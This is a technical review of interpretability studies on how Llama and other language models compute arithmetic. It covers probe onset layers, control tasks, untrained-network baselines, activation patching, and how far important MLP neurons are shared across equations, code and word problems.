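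The size of the shortfall at earlier layers is unknown, because a perfect linear reader may not exist there. There is probably some shortfall, which would move the onset to a later layer. A probe trained on little data can read the answer only if it stands out strongly from everything else in the stream. If the MLP blocks gradually strengthen the answer from layer 16, a well-trained probe might pass 50% at layer 17 and a poorly trained one at layer 19.

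In the same 8B model, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answers to bare equations from layer 16 rather than layer 19. Their probes had more than twenty times as many examples, because about 230,000 of their equations have a one-token answer and the model gets 95% of them right. Their answers were also easier to predict, because sums, differences and quotients of numbers up to 300 never exceed 600. It is unclear how much each of these differences, or the lack of a stated threshold, contributes to the three-layer gap. But the choice of prompts, probe data and criterion can evidently move the onset for bare equations by three layers in one model, so the layer 19 result depends on the measurement as much as on the model.

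Too little data could also create a false agreement between formats. All nine sets are short of examples to a similar degree, so the measured onset might be delayed by about the same amount in each, and the comparison between formats would still be valid. But a weak probe may detect the answer only after the upper layers have made it very strong. If the upper layers do this at the same depth for every prompt, the measured onsets will agree even if the answer first appeared at layer 16 for equations and layer 18 for word problems.

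Varying the amount of training data would check this directly. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) did so for probes of grammatical categories, reducing the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. The arithmetic probes could instead be trained on more data, because the models answered at least 20,000 additions, 20,000 subtractions and 20,000 divisions correctly in each format, and the probe sets seem to have used about an eighth of them. If the onset stayed at layer 19 for all three formats with eight times the data, the shortage would no longer be a concern.

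Using the same problems in each format would also help. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that McNemar's test, a standard test of whether one classifier is more accurate than another, requires results on matching examples. Naganna and colleagues filtered each format separately, so their probes did not all see the same problems. With matched sets, they could have checked for each pair of numbers whether the answer became readable at the same layer in every format.

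### Only the successful calculations

Keeping only correctly answered prompts means that the probe's target is always the number the model produced, but it also removes some of the differences between formats that the experiment is meant to find.

Filtering out prompts that the model answers wrongly could make word problems look more like equations than they do in general. Suppose that processing the story delays the operands by a varying number of layers. The model has to finish the calculation by the last layer, so a long delay makes a wrong answer more likely, and the word problems that remain would tend to be those with short delays. For multiplication in the 8B model, filtering removes 35% of the word problems, 25% of the equations and 3% of the code prompts. In the 1B model, it removes 79% of the equations.

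The products that remain are probably also easier. The 528 that the 1B model solves as equations may be mostly products of small or round numbers, which appear often in training text, and the model may recall them without calculating. The 1,846 that it solves as code must include many harder ones. This difference in problems could hide a difference in onset between formats or create one.

This is less of a concern for addition, subtraction and division if the models get most of them right in every format, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy. Probing the failures would show more, such as whether the right answer to a failed word problem becomes readable at layer 19 and is then outranked by another token in a later layer, or never becomes readable. Naganna and colleagues examine failures in their activation-transfer experiments, but not with probes.

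### A common schedule for preparing the output

Every prompt in the experiment ends just before a one-token answer, so the upper layers always have to raise that token's score above all the others. If a model always does this at the same depth, answers will become readable there whatever calculation came before.

The weights provide some evidence for such a schedule. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found "prediction neurons" in 11 models. These neurons push the output towards particular tokens. They begin to appear about halfway through the layers and are most numerous at around 85% of the depth. A neuron's output vector is the same for every prompt, so changing the format can't move these neurons to another layer. In Llama-3-8B, those depths are layer 16 and about layer 27, and the onset at layer 19 lies between them.

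An older paper, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), followed the final token through several models and tasks. The model first represented the input to the required relation, then an MLP block added a vector that turned it into the output, and later layers changed the result little. Models with very different numbers of layers went through these stages at similar relative depths. Largely unrelated tasks therefore shared the same sequence of stages, though presumably not the neurons that held the answers.

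Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked more closely at what different layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and on school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the layers' contributions to the residual stream drop sharply relative to its size. Skipping a layer in the second half still damages the prediction of the current token but has almost no effect on later tokens. At about the same depth, the logit lens's predictions begin to approach the model's final prediction. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token, using information gathered in the first half.

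They also tested whether harder problems use more layers. Their depth score, an average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later computation, did not increase with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. In an arithmetic example in Llama 3.1 8B, every token of the problem mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation did not use deeper layers than earlier ones. If depth doesn't change with difficulty, we would expect equations and Python code to share an onset layer whether or not the model solves them by the same method.

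The schedule may be less rigid in some models. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short family stories with one-token answers, a set-up close to that of the arithmetic studies. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories required up to ten steps. With the logit lens, words for family relations became readable about two thirds of the way up in every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories, as expected under a fixed schedule. But these models were poor at the task, and a rise in family words may show only that the model has recognised what kind of word should come next.

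In the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on easier stories. Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to Llama-3-8B and has the same number of layers. Such a model can evidently reach an answer later when the problem takes more steps, so Naganna and colleagues might have seen a delay for word problems in the 8B model if these required more steps at the final token. They saw no delay as large as a layer, or at least none that moved the crossing. The 8B result is therefore some evidence against a purely fixed schedule, but only modest evidence, because a story about a baker adds much less work than a chain of ten family relations, and the model can do some of that work at earlier tokens, such as "sells".

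The schedule could also be a final phase of fixed length. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and compared which directions of the residual stream the lenses relied on. They distinguish three phases, in the last of which the model aligns the winning token with the output matrix. This last phase takes about a fifth of the layers on average. It has almost the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, while the middle phase grows with depth.

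If the onset marked the start of a fixed-length final phase like the one Lombardo and colleagues describe, it would come at about the same distance from the top in all three Llama models. Counting the onset layer itself, 13 layers remain in the 8B model, 10 in the 3B model and 2 in the 1B model. If Llama models have such a phase, the answer becomes readable well before it in the two larger models, while the 1B model's onset could fall inside it. A fixed final phase could therefore explain why the formats agree in the 1B model, but the explanation for the larger models would have to involve the middle layers.

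Lombardo and colleagues' results also suggest that "the layer at which the model has the answer" is not well defined until someone specifies the probe. On ordinary text, in models with 32 billion parameters, their trained lens ranked the model's eventual token first at about 20% of positions from the first layer, while the logit lens found almost nothing until the last phase. This doesn't mean that sums are readable at layer 1, because many words in ordinary text are easy to guess from the word before, and an equals sign gives no such help.

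Researchers could test whether the onset layer reflects the calculation or only when the model prepares number tokens for output. They could add prompts that end in a one-token number but require no arithmetic, such as a request to repeat a number from earlier in the text, and others that require two operations, such as 226 − 68 + 31. If the onset were at layer 19 for all of them, it would reflect output preparation. If it moved with the amount of calculation but stayed the same across formats, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared computation.

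### Separate probes and a search from layer 16

Each format has its own probe, so even if the answer became linearly readable at exactly the same layer in all three formats, the model might still represent it along different directions in each.

Naganna and colleagues report that, within each format, their probes recover an answer direction common to all four operators. But they trained the probes on a mixture of operators, so high accuracy is weaker evidence of a common direction than it seems. Suppose the model represents the answer 158 along a direction u for additions and along an orthogonal direction v for multiplications. A probe whose weight vector for 158 is u + v would respond to both, and it could reach high accuracy even though the operators shared no direction. If a probe trained only on additions also worked on multiplications, that would rule this out.

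A probe trained on all three formats together could likewise combine three unrelated codes. Training a probe on equations and testing it on word problems would be more informative, but the paper reports no test of one format's probe on another. In such a test, a constant offset between formats, caused by their final tokens' different embeddings, could make the probe fail even if the answers lay along parallel directions. Subtracting each format's average residual stream vector first would remove this offset.

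The paper reports no control task for the probes either. This matters less than in some other studies, because memorising the training prompts wouldn't raise test accuracy. The paper also has no baseline from a network with random weights, so the probe curves alone don't show how much of the readable answer depends on what the model learned in training.

Naganna and colleagues base their claim that the formats share a computation on neuron experiments, and use the probes mainly to decide which layers to search. In the 8B model, they search for important neurons from layer 16 onwards, three layers before the onset in their own table, and describe this range as covering both the emergence of the calculation and its execution. This makes sense if neurons build up the answer gradually, since layers 16 to 18 would then contribute to a number that the probe can't yet read in half of the prompts.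 Starting early also means that the search doesn't depend on layer 19 being the exact onset. The 1B model's layers end at 15, so its search must have started earlier, but the paper doesn't give the starting layer.

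## What a readable answer does and does not show about computation

The onset layers for equations, code and word problems mark where a trained classifier, called a probe, can read the answer from a model's state. The model may not have calculated the answer there, because the probe can do part of the calculation itself from operands that attention has already copied to the final token. The probe can also read a finished answer that no later layer uses. To test whether the probe is doing some of the calculation, researchers compare it with baselines that give it no finished result to read. To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, they change the model's state and check how the output changes.

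### How a linear probe can add

Just as a regression probe can subtract two numbers that the residual stream holds along separate directions, a classifier can add two operands that no layer has combined yet. Write x for the sum of the two numbers, which the probe can form with one set of weights, and give every candidate answer s the score

score(s) = s · x − s²/2

If x is the correct sum, the score for a candidate answer s equals x²/2 − (s − x)²/2. The first term is the same for every candidate, so the score is highest when s = x. For 226 + 68, the candidate 294 scores 43,218 and its neighbour 293 scores 43,217.5. The method works only if the residual stream stores the numbers precisely enough to determine x to within half a unit. The same probe does subtraction if x is the difference instead of the sum.

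*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* raises the possibility that a probe calculates the answer itself, because its probes recovered the correct answer even where the model got it wrong. It argues against this on the grounds that such a probe should succeed wherever the operands are available, yet accuracy was high only in deeper layers. That argument depends on when the operands reach the token that the probe reads. In Llama3-8B, attention copies them to the equals sign in layers 15 and 16, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the answer to bare equations becomes readable at layer 16. A probe that did the addition itself would start to succeed at the same depth. If probes do the addition, a shared onset across prompt formats would show only that the operands arrive at the same depth in every format.

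Some quantities are beyond a linear probe if the numbers are stored separately. Take a probe that has to tell sums ending in 0 from sums ending in 5:

| | + 30 | + 35 |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 50 | 55 |
| **25** | 55 | 60 |

If a layer only stores the two operands separately, a linear probe's score for "ends in 0" minus its score for "ends in 5" is a contribution from the first number, plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. For the probe to be correct, this difference must be positive for 20 + 30 and 25 + 35, and negative for 20 + 35 and 25 + 30. That is impossible because both pairs of sums use the same four numbers in the same positions, so the differences add up to the same total for each pair. Therefore, if a linear probe reliably reads the last digit of sums, some layer has already combined the operands.

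A carry is easier for a linear probe to read than a single digit, because the probe can add the two units digits and check whether the total is at least 10. This may be why Yan's probes read carries, and sums within a block of ten, at earlier layers than they read single digits.

Naganna and colleagues trained their probes on all four operators together, which gives some protection because raising the second number raises a sum but lowers a difference. For example, 80 + 70 and 210 − 60 both equal 150, while 80 + 60 and 210 − 70 both equal 140. By the same argument about totals, no linear probe can get all four of these answers right if the stream holds the numbers and the operator separately. The protection is only partial because a probe can pass the 50% threshold by answering half of the test prompts correctly.

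### Control tasks and selectivity

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the usual check on a probe's own abilities in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that label each word of a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Their control task keeps the words and the labels but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

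selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's meaningless labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, which its part-of-speech accuracy alone would not show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on whether high accuracy comes from the model's representation or from the probe.

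Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. An onset layer is also found by comparing layers, so using a control task might change which layer is identified as the onset.

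Arithmetic needs a different kind of control task. If every equation had its own random label, any probe would score at chance on the test equations. The labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, as words do. One option is a fixed table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of units digits. In 226 + 68 the units digits are 6 and 8, so the correct label in the real task is 4, while the label in the table might be 3. If a probe predicted the real digit 95% of the time and the table's digit 20% of the time (invented figures), its selectivity would be 75 points.

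A high control score doesn't always mean that a probe is untrustworthy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a trained prompt in place of a separate classifier. It scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that a representation may contain information useful for the control task even when the labels are random. In arithmetic, a layer that keeps both operands in an easily readable form would help a probe learn the random table, so a high control score there could be due as much to the layer as to the probe.

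### Raw digits and untrained networks

Two other baselines test whether a quantity was readable before the model learned anything. One is the same probe trained directly on the input, and the other is the same probe trained on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random networks as a standard comparison. For probing, the comparison removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of other effects.

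Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, ran both baselines on an arithmetic task. A small transformer read the digits of a number n and wrote the digits of n/2 if n was even, or 3n + 1 if it was odd. The numbers were in base 8, where 173 is written 255 and the result, 520, is written 1010. Linear probes read several quantities from the encoder, the half of the model that processes the input:

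| Probe trained on | n mod 16 | Carry into the second digit from the right | Leading digit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input digits | 100% | 100% | 60.7% |
| Encoder with random weights | 100% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Encoder after 2,000 training steps | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Encoder after 160,000 training steps | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder of n after division by 8 is its last digit in base 8, and the remainder after division by 16 depends only on that digit and whether the one before it is odd. Any representation that encodes each digit separately therefore makes these remainders readable. The leading digit of the result, by contrast, can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez projected the encoder states onto the two directions that best separate the leading digits, the states formed a distinct cluster for each digit only after training.

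The contrast in accuracy is smaller because the random encoder already reaches 85.2%. Random layers combine their inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a probe can pick out the combinations that help. Comparing only against raw inputs would therefore have attributed to training about 25 points that a random network also provides. Control tasks would not have revealed this problem, because probes trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation, including the untrained encoder's, from which the remainders were perfectly readable.

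The probe could also read the leading digit with 93.9% accuracy at training step 2,000, well before the model generalised to new numbers at about step 44,000.

The same paper reports similar results for Pythia-160M, a small language model, at the last token of the input. When the model's weights were random, a probe read n mod 8 perfectly and n mod 16 with 73% to 94% accuracy. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, a probe also read n mod 16 perfectly.

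In Llama 3, any property of an operand below 1,000 is a property of a single token, so a probe can look it up without any arithmetic. Together with the limits of linear probes, this suggests which quantities are good evidence that a model has combined two numbers:

| Quantity | Can a linear probe get it from two separately stored numbers? |
|---|---|
| Digits, parity or size of one operand | Yes, from that operand alone |
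| Which operand is larger | Yes, by subtracting |
| A carry in an addition | Yes, by adding digits and applying a threshold |
| Whether a product is even | Yes, because one even operand is enough |
| The whole sum, in a set with only additions | Yes, if the numbers are stored precisely |
| Last digit of a sum or a product | No |
| The answer, in a set with mixed operators | Not for every problem |

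The last two rows are the safest targets, though they still need an untrained network as a baseline, since random layers also combine numbers.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A model may compute a quantity without using it to produce its answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets such as ([{}]) in the right order. Probes could read how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true counts on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the probe used did not lower the models' accuracy. The models relied on attention from each closing bracket to the bracket it had to match. Blocking that attention link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random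 link lowered it by about one.

Further interventions showed that the depth directions help to steer attention, so Sharma and colleagues showed only that the output doesn't depend on reading depth from the residual stream. They note that their tasks require the model to find one matching token. Arithmetic requires the model to combine several quantities, and the gap between the information that is readable and the information the model uses may be smaller there.

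Probes can also miss activations that affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations from the parts of the image that contained objects changed the model's answer, although probes found little information about the count in them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same parts of the image, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. If arithmetic works similarly, the final token could already determine the answer several layers before a linear probe can read it.

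### Four claims about 23 × 17

Kumar and colleagues tested how often readable quantities in arithmetic pass stricter checks. In their running example, 23 × 17 = 391, the written method starts with the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe trained to read the last digit could succeed by reading 21 instead. They therefore distinguish four claims that people tend to treat as one when a probe succeeds.

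The first is decodability, which requires only that average activations differ by more than chance.

The second claim is about the shape in which models arrange numbers. Earlier work found circles and helices, so Kumar and colleagues fitted several such shapes to the activations and required the best one to beat a smooth curve by a Bayes factor of about 150. The best fit for the last digit of a product was a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the value) in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, and a torus in Pythia-6.9B.

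The third claim is ownership, that the shape belongs to the quantity and is not inherited from related quantities. The test removed the directions that encode the related quantities, then fitted the shape again. For the last digit of a product, the related quantities include the operands, their units digits, the carry and the partial product 21. If the evidence for the shape grew, the quantity counted as owning it. Otherwise, the shape counted as inherited. The last digit of a product inherited its shape in every test.

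The fourth claim is that the model uses the shape to produce its answer. Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that lies along the shape with its average, and compared the effect on the correct answer's logit with the effect of removing random directions. They counted an effect of at least 0.5 logits as a pass. For the last digit of a product, the logit fell by an average of 0.78 in GPT-J, 0.82 in Pythia and 0.40 in Llama, so the digit passed in GPT-J and Pythia but not in Llama.

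The tests covered 108 quantities from two-digit addition and multiplication, at five layers in each model and under three treatments of the activations. One treatment removed the direction that the model uses to output the answer. A "cell" is one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and treatment.

| Test | Cells that passed |
|---|---|
| Decodable, with untreated activations | 1,445 of 1,620 (89%) |
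| Owns its shape | 253 of 1,330 (19%) |
| Owns its shape and affects the output | 103 of 1,330 (8%) |
| Passes all four tests, with the strictest standard for shape | 46 of 1,330 (3%) |

The other 1,077 tested shapes, or 81%, were inherited. Kumar and colleagues call the count of 46 conservative because a cell that narrowly misses the threshold at any stage is excluded. The count also depends on their lists of related quantities, which they fixed before the experiments. An omission from a list could make an inherited shape look like the quantity's own. Removing too much could have the opposite effect.

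One cell that passed is the sum of the two tens digits (3 for 23 + 17) in GPT-J at layer 20. Removing the directions for the separate digits made the sum's shape clearer, and removing that shape lowered accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the model has combined the two digits into a quantity it uses.

Inherited shapes affected the output in 42% of cells and owned shapes in 41%, so the 46 cells don't imply that only 3% of readable quantities matter to the model. We should also expect a result's shape to be inherited. The partial product of the units completely determines the last digit of a product, so removing the partial product should remove the digit's shape too, even in a model that calculates the digit and depends on it. None of the 217 cells for answer digits and carries passed the ownership test. The test helps to show which quantity a probe has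 found, but it is a poor test of whether a model has computed an answer.

### Readable at layer 5, effective at layer 22

The effects at different layers bear more directly on the onset. For six main quantities in addition, Kumar and colleagues removed everything that their probes had found and measured the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 (GPT-J) or 16 | Layer 20 (GPT-J) or 24 | Layer 24 (GPT-J) or 28 |
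|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −1.9 | −15.6 | −53.0 | −17.1 | −12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −28.3 | −6.4 | −15.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.5 | −1.5 | −47.3 | −19.1 | −29.5 |

In Llama, removing the information the probes found at layers 4 and 8 did not change performance. Removing it at layer 16, after attention has brought the operands to the equals sign, lowered performance by 28 points. The model may still use the early information, because it can recover from the loss if a later attention head brings the same numbers to the equals sign again.

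Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point in a forum discussion about how Qwen 2.5 7B multiplies. The model writes products such as 7 × 24 = 168 one digit at a time. Another participant had trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the output digit, and the layer 20 probe was right 50.8% of the time. Batson remarked that the probe was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, and he doubted that the model had done any active computation so early. He suspected that attention had moved information about the problem to the token long before the MLP blocks used it. Even a little information helps predict the last digit of a product, because knowing that one operand is even rules out half of the digits.

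Batson preferred to estimate what the model had computed by patching. Batson replaced the residual stream with one from problems that had a different answer, and checked whether the model then gave that answer. The model almost never did when the replacement was at layer 20. The probability that it did rose from layer 22 and levelled off by layer 24, where the logit lens had barely begun to detect the answer. These are informal results on one model, but they show that the methods can disagree widely on the same kind of problem. The probe's confidence did not indicate when the calculation took place, and the logit lens detected the answer later than patching did.

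### What an onset measurement would need

A raw-input baseline for the three-format comparison would train the same probe on the operands and operator instead of the model's activations. For word problems, the input would also need to include the words, because "sells" takes the place of a minus sign. The onset for each format would then be the first layer at which the probe on the activations exceeds that format's baseline accuracy by a stated margin. Training a separate probe for each operator would show how much mixing operators keeps the probe from computing the answer itself, since a probe trained only on additions can learn to add the operands.

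The untrained-network control needs a curve of probe accuracy across all layers for each prompt format. A Llama model with random weights would probably spread its attention across the whole prompt, so the final token of a long word problem would carry a weaker signal from the numbers than the equals sign of a short equation. With nearly a thousand possible answers, accuracy may stay close to zero at every layer, in which case the published onset layers would not need to change. The test requires no further training of the language model.

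A control task also has to run at every layer and in every format, with the same random table. If operands become easier to read at different layers in code and in word problems, selectivity could start to rise at different layers in the two formats even where accuracy starts to rise at the same layer.

To test whether the model uses the answer that the probe reads, researchers would have to intervene at one layer at a time. They could take pairs of equations with different answers, replace the final token's state in one equation with the state from the other, and find the first layer at which the model gives the other equation's answer more than half the time. They could then repeat this within code and within word problems to find that layer for each format. Replacing the whole state also transfers the operands, so a switch at layer 16 could mean that the model calculates the new answer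 in later layers. Transferring only the directions that the answer probe reads, with random directions as a control, would help show whether the transferred answer itself causes the switch. Naganna and colleagues intervened on neurons across all the later layers together, so their experiments test whether the formats share neurons, but not whether the answer takes effect at the same layer in each format.

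## The neurons that equations, code and word problems share

Naganna and colleagues tested whether the formats share MLP neurons by ranking the neurons in layers 16 to 31 of the 8B model at the final token, separately for each format and operator. They then experimented on the neurons that all three formats shared.

### Ranking 229,000 neurons

Those sixteen layers contain about 229,000 neurons. Exact activation patching measures them one at a time. If the replacement activation for "226 - 68 =" comes from a prompt whose answer is 38, the neuron's effect is:

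effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before patching, and P\* is the same probability afterwards. If the probability of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and the probability of 158 falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the two terms are 1 and 0.5, and the effect is 0.75. Because the changes are relative, doubling a tiny probability can add more to the effect than a large fall in the probability of the right answer.

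Measuring every neuron this way on 100 prompts would take about 23 million runs of the model for each format and operator. Naganna and colleagues therefore began with attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the score changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron. The estimate is poor where the score changes at a different rate over a large change in activation than over a small one. They used it only to choose 2,000 candidates per layer, then measured those exactly and kept the best 200 in each layer.

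The candidates were the neurons with the highest mean effect plus one standard deviation. Among neurons with the same mean, this rule favours those with less consistent effects, although it was meant to favour large and consistent ones. For example, a neuron whose effect is 0 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the rest outranks one whose effect is always 0.2. This may suit arithmetic, because a neuron for multiples of 8 matters only in some problems, and the 2,000 candidates probably include both kinds of neuron.

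### How far the three lists overlap

The three-way Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose each format had a list of four neurons in some layer:

| Format | Neurons on its list |
|---|---|
| Equation | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Code | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Word problem | 1, 2, 6, 7 |

Two neurons appear on all three lists and seven appear on at least one, so the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29. The equation and code lists alone share three of the five neurons that appear on either, an overlap of 0.60. Three-way overlaps therefore tend to look low compared with pairwise ones.

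For all four operators, the overlap peaks when the lists hold roughly 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and falls as they get longer. Naganna and colleagues conclude that a small core of neurons is used for every format, while neurons further down the ranking are more specific to one format. Noise could also cause the decline, because neurons further down have small effects and 100 prompts may not be enough to rank them reliably. Even two lists made from different sets of equations might then diverge. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits found from two halves of the same set of prompts, where a circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuits overlapped by only 0.58, compared with 0.03 for random sets of connections.

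For addition, the three formats share 784 neurons. If these come from the lists of 200 per layer, as the paper's description implies, they make up about a quarter of each format's 3,200. Random lists of that length would share fewer than one neuron. The paper doesn't report pairwise overlaps, but this count means that any two formats must overlap by at least 0.14 and that the three pairs can't average more than 0.45.

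The formats share more neurons than different tasks do in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which found neuron overlaps of at most 0.12 between the tasks' circuits. But Nikankin and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.54 between two operators when both were posed as equations. The two studies ranked neurons somewhat differently, but rewriting an addition as code or a story seems to change the list of important neurons more than turning it into a subtraction does. This is evidence against the idea that format hardly matters at the level of neurons.

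Circuits with low overlap can still share a mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues compared the circuit for "10 + 50 =" with the one for "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". The two overlapped by only 0.35, yet each worked on the other's prompts. On the questions, the equation circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00, compared with 0.97 for the question circuit. On the equations, the question circuit had a faithfulness of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the equation circuit.

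Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, explain that this can happen because a few shared connections may account for much of a circuit's performance, while a count of overlapping connections gives them no extra weight. In five models, the circuits they found for sums in numerals and sums in number words were similar. The circuits for school word problems fell somewhere between those for calculating and those for merely converting notation, but Llama-3.1-8B got only 11% of the word problems right, so its circuit for them is uncertain. A circuit's success on another task's prompts isn't conclusive either. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for spelling out an expression in words could also do the calculation reasonably well, until Kisako and colleagues cut it down to the connections it needed.

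### Keeping only the shared neurons, and removing them

In the keep-only test, Naganna and colleagues mean-ablated every neuron from layer 16 upwards that wasn't in the shared set. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model when they drew the shared set from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Faithfulness improved more gradually for multiplication and division. Only neurons on all three lists are kept, so the shared set is much smaller than each list. For addition, lists of 200 would leave about 49 neurons per layer, or one in 300.

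They describe the shared neurons as sufficient for arithmetic within the late MLP blocks. That qualification matters because the test left all attention heads and every neuron below layer 16 working. The model could still read the story about the baker, work out that "sells" means subtraction and bring the numbers to the final token, using whatever parts each format needs. The test does not show whether those parts are shared.

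Faithfulness is also defined as zero for a model with every head and every neuron ablated, so a model with attention and the early layers intact could score above zero with no late neurons at all. The fair comparison is with an equal number of randomly chosen late neurons, and the shared set scored higher for every operator and format.

The knockout test does the reverse, ablating the shared neurons and leaving the rest intact. Faithfulness fell quickly as the shared set grew, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Random neurons are a weak control, though, because most neurons contribute little to any sum. A more informative control would ablate neurons that rank just as high but appear on only one format's list. If that did as much damage, the knockout would show only that highly ranked neurons are important.

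*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used a similar but stricter control, comparing the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. The circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the damage was usually about equal once each circuit included 5% of the components. Such circuits share many components across tasks, so single neurons may be more specific to a task.

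Ranking the neurons separately for each format was a sound choice. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an even mixture of additions and an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. The resulting circuit scored well on both, with 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A search on pooled equations, code and word problems could likewise have combined three mechanisms into one faithful circuit.

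### Whether a neuron does the same job in each format

A neuron could matter in every format and still respond to different things in each. To check, Naganna and colleagues matched the shared neurons to rules by Nikankin and colleagues' method, and grouped the rules into families such as "result in a certain range" or "operand with a certain remainder". The results for the 8B model were:

| Operator | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Exact match | Pairwise similarity | Three-way similarity |
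|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Average | | | 30.6% | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The exact-match figure is so much lower because one neuron can belong to several families, and a single difference in its labels rules out an exact match. For example, a neuron might have the labels "result range", "result remainder" and "result digit pattern" in equations and in code, but only the range and digit-pattern labels in word problems. Its pairwise similarities are 1, 0.67 and 0.67, which average 0.78, and its three-way similarity is 0.67, but its exact match is zero. A neuron can also lose a label by falling from just above the 60% cut-off to just below it, with almost no change in what it does.

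Exact matches are also much rarer by chance. When Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels among the neurons, only 1% to 5% of the neurons matched exactly, but pairwise similarity for multiplication was still 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the real labels. The 30.6% exact-match rate is therefore further above chance than the 0.75 similarity.

Some of the agreement comes from the method. To test a rule about the result, the method multiplies a neuron's activation on each problem by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer. That vector is the same in all three formats, so if it favours multiples of 8, the neuron could get the label "result divisible by 8" in every format, even if its activation in code and word problems hardly depended on the numbers. The shuffling test doesn't correct for this, because it separates the labels from the neurons whose vectors helped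 to produce them. Correlating each neuron's raw activations on the same pairs of numbers across formats would avoid the problem.

The labels also show what kind of neuron the formats share. For addition in the 8B model, between 75% and 81% of the labels in each format concern the result, and the rest concern the operands. In the 1B model, 44% to 64% concern the result.

### Repairing a failed equation

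The 8B model solves some problems as code or as a story but gets them wrong as equations. Naganna and colleagues took up to 600 such problems for each operator and direction of transfer. They recorded the shared neurons' activations at the final token of the successful prompt, put them into the failed run at its final token, and left everything else alone. The model then gave the right answer at these rates:

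| Operator | From code to equation | From word problem to equation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | over 97% |
| Subtraction | over 97% | over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | varies, and falls with longer lists | about 90% |

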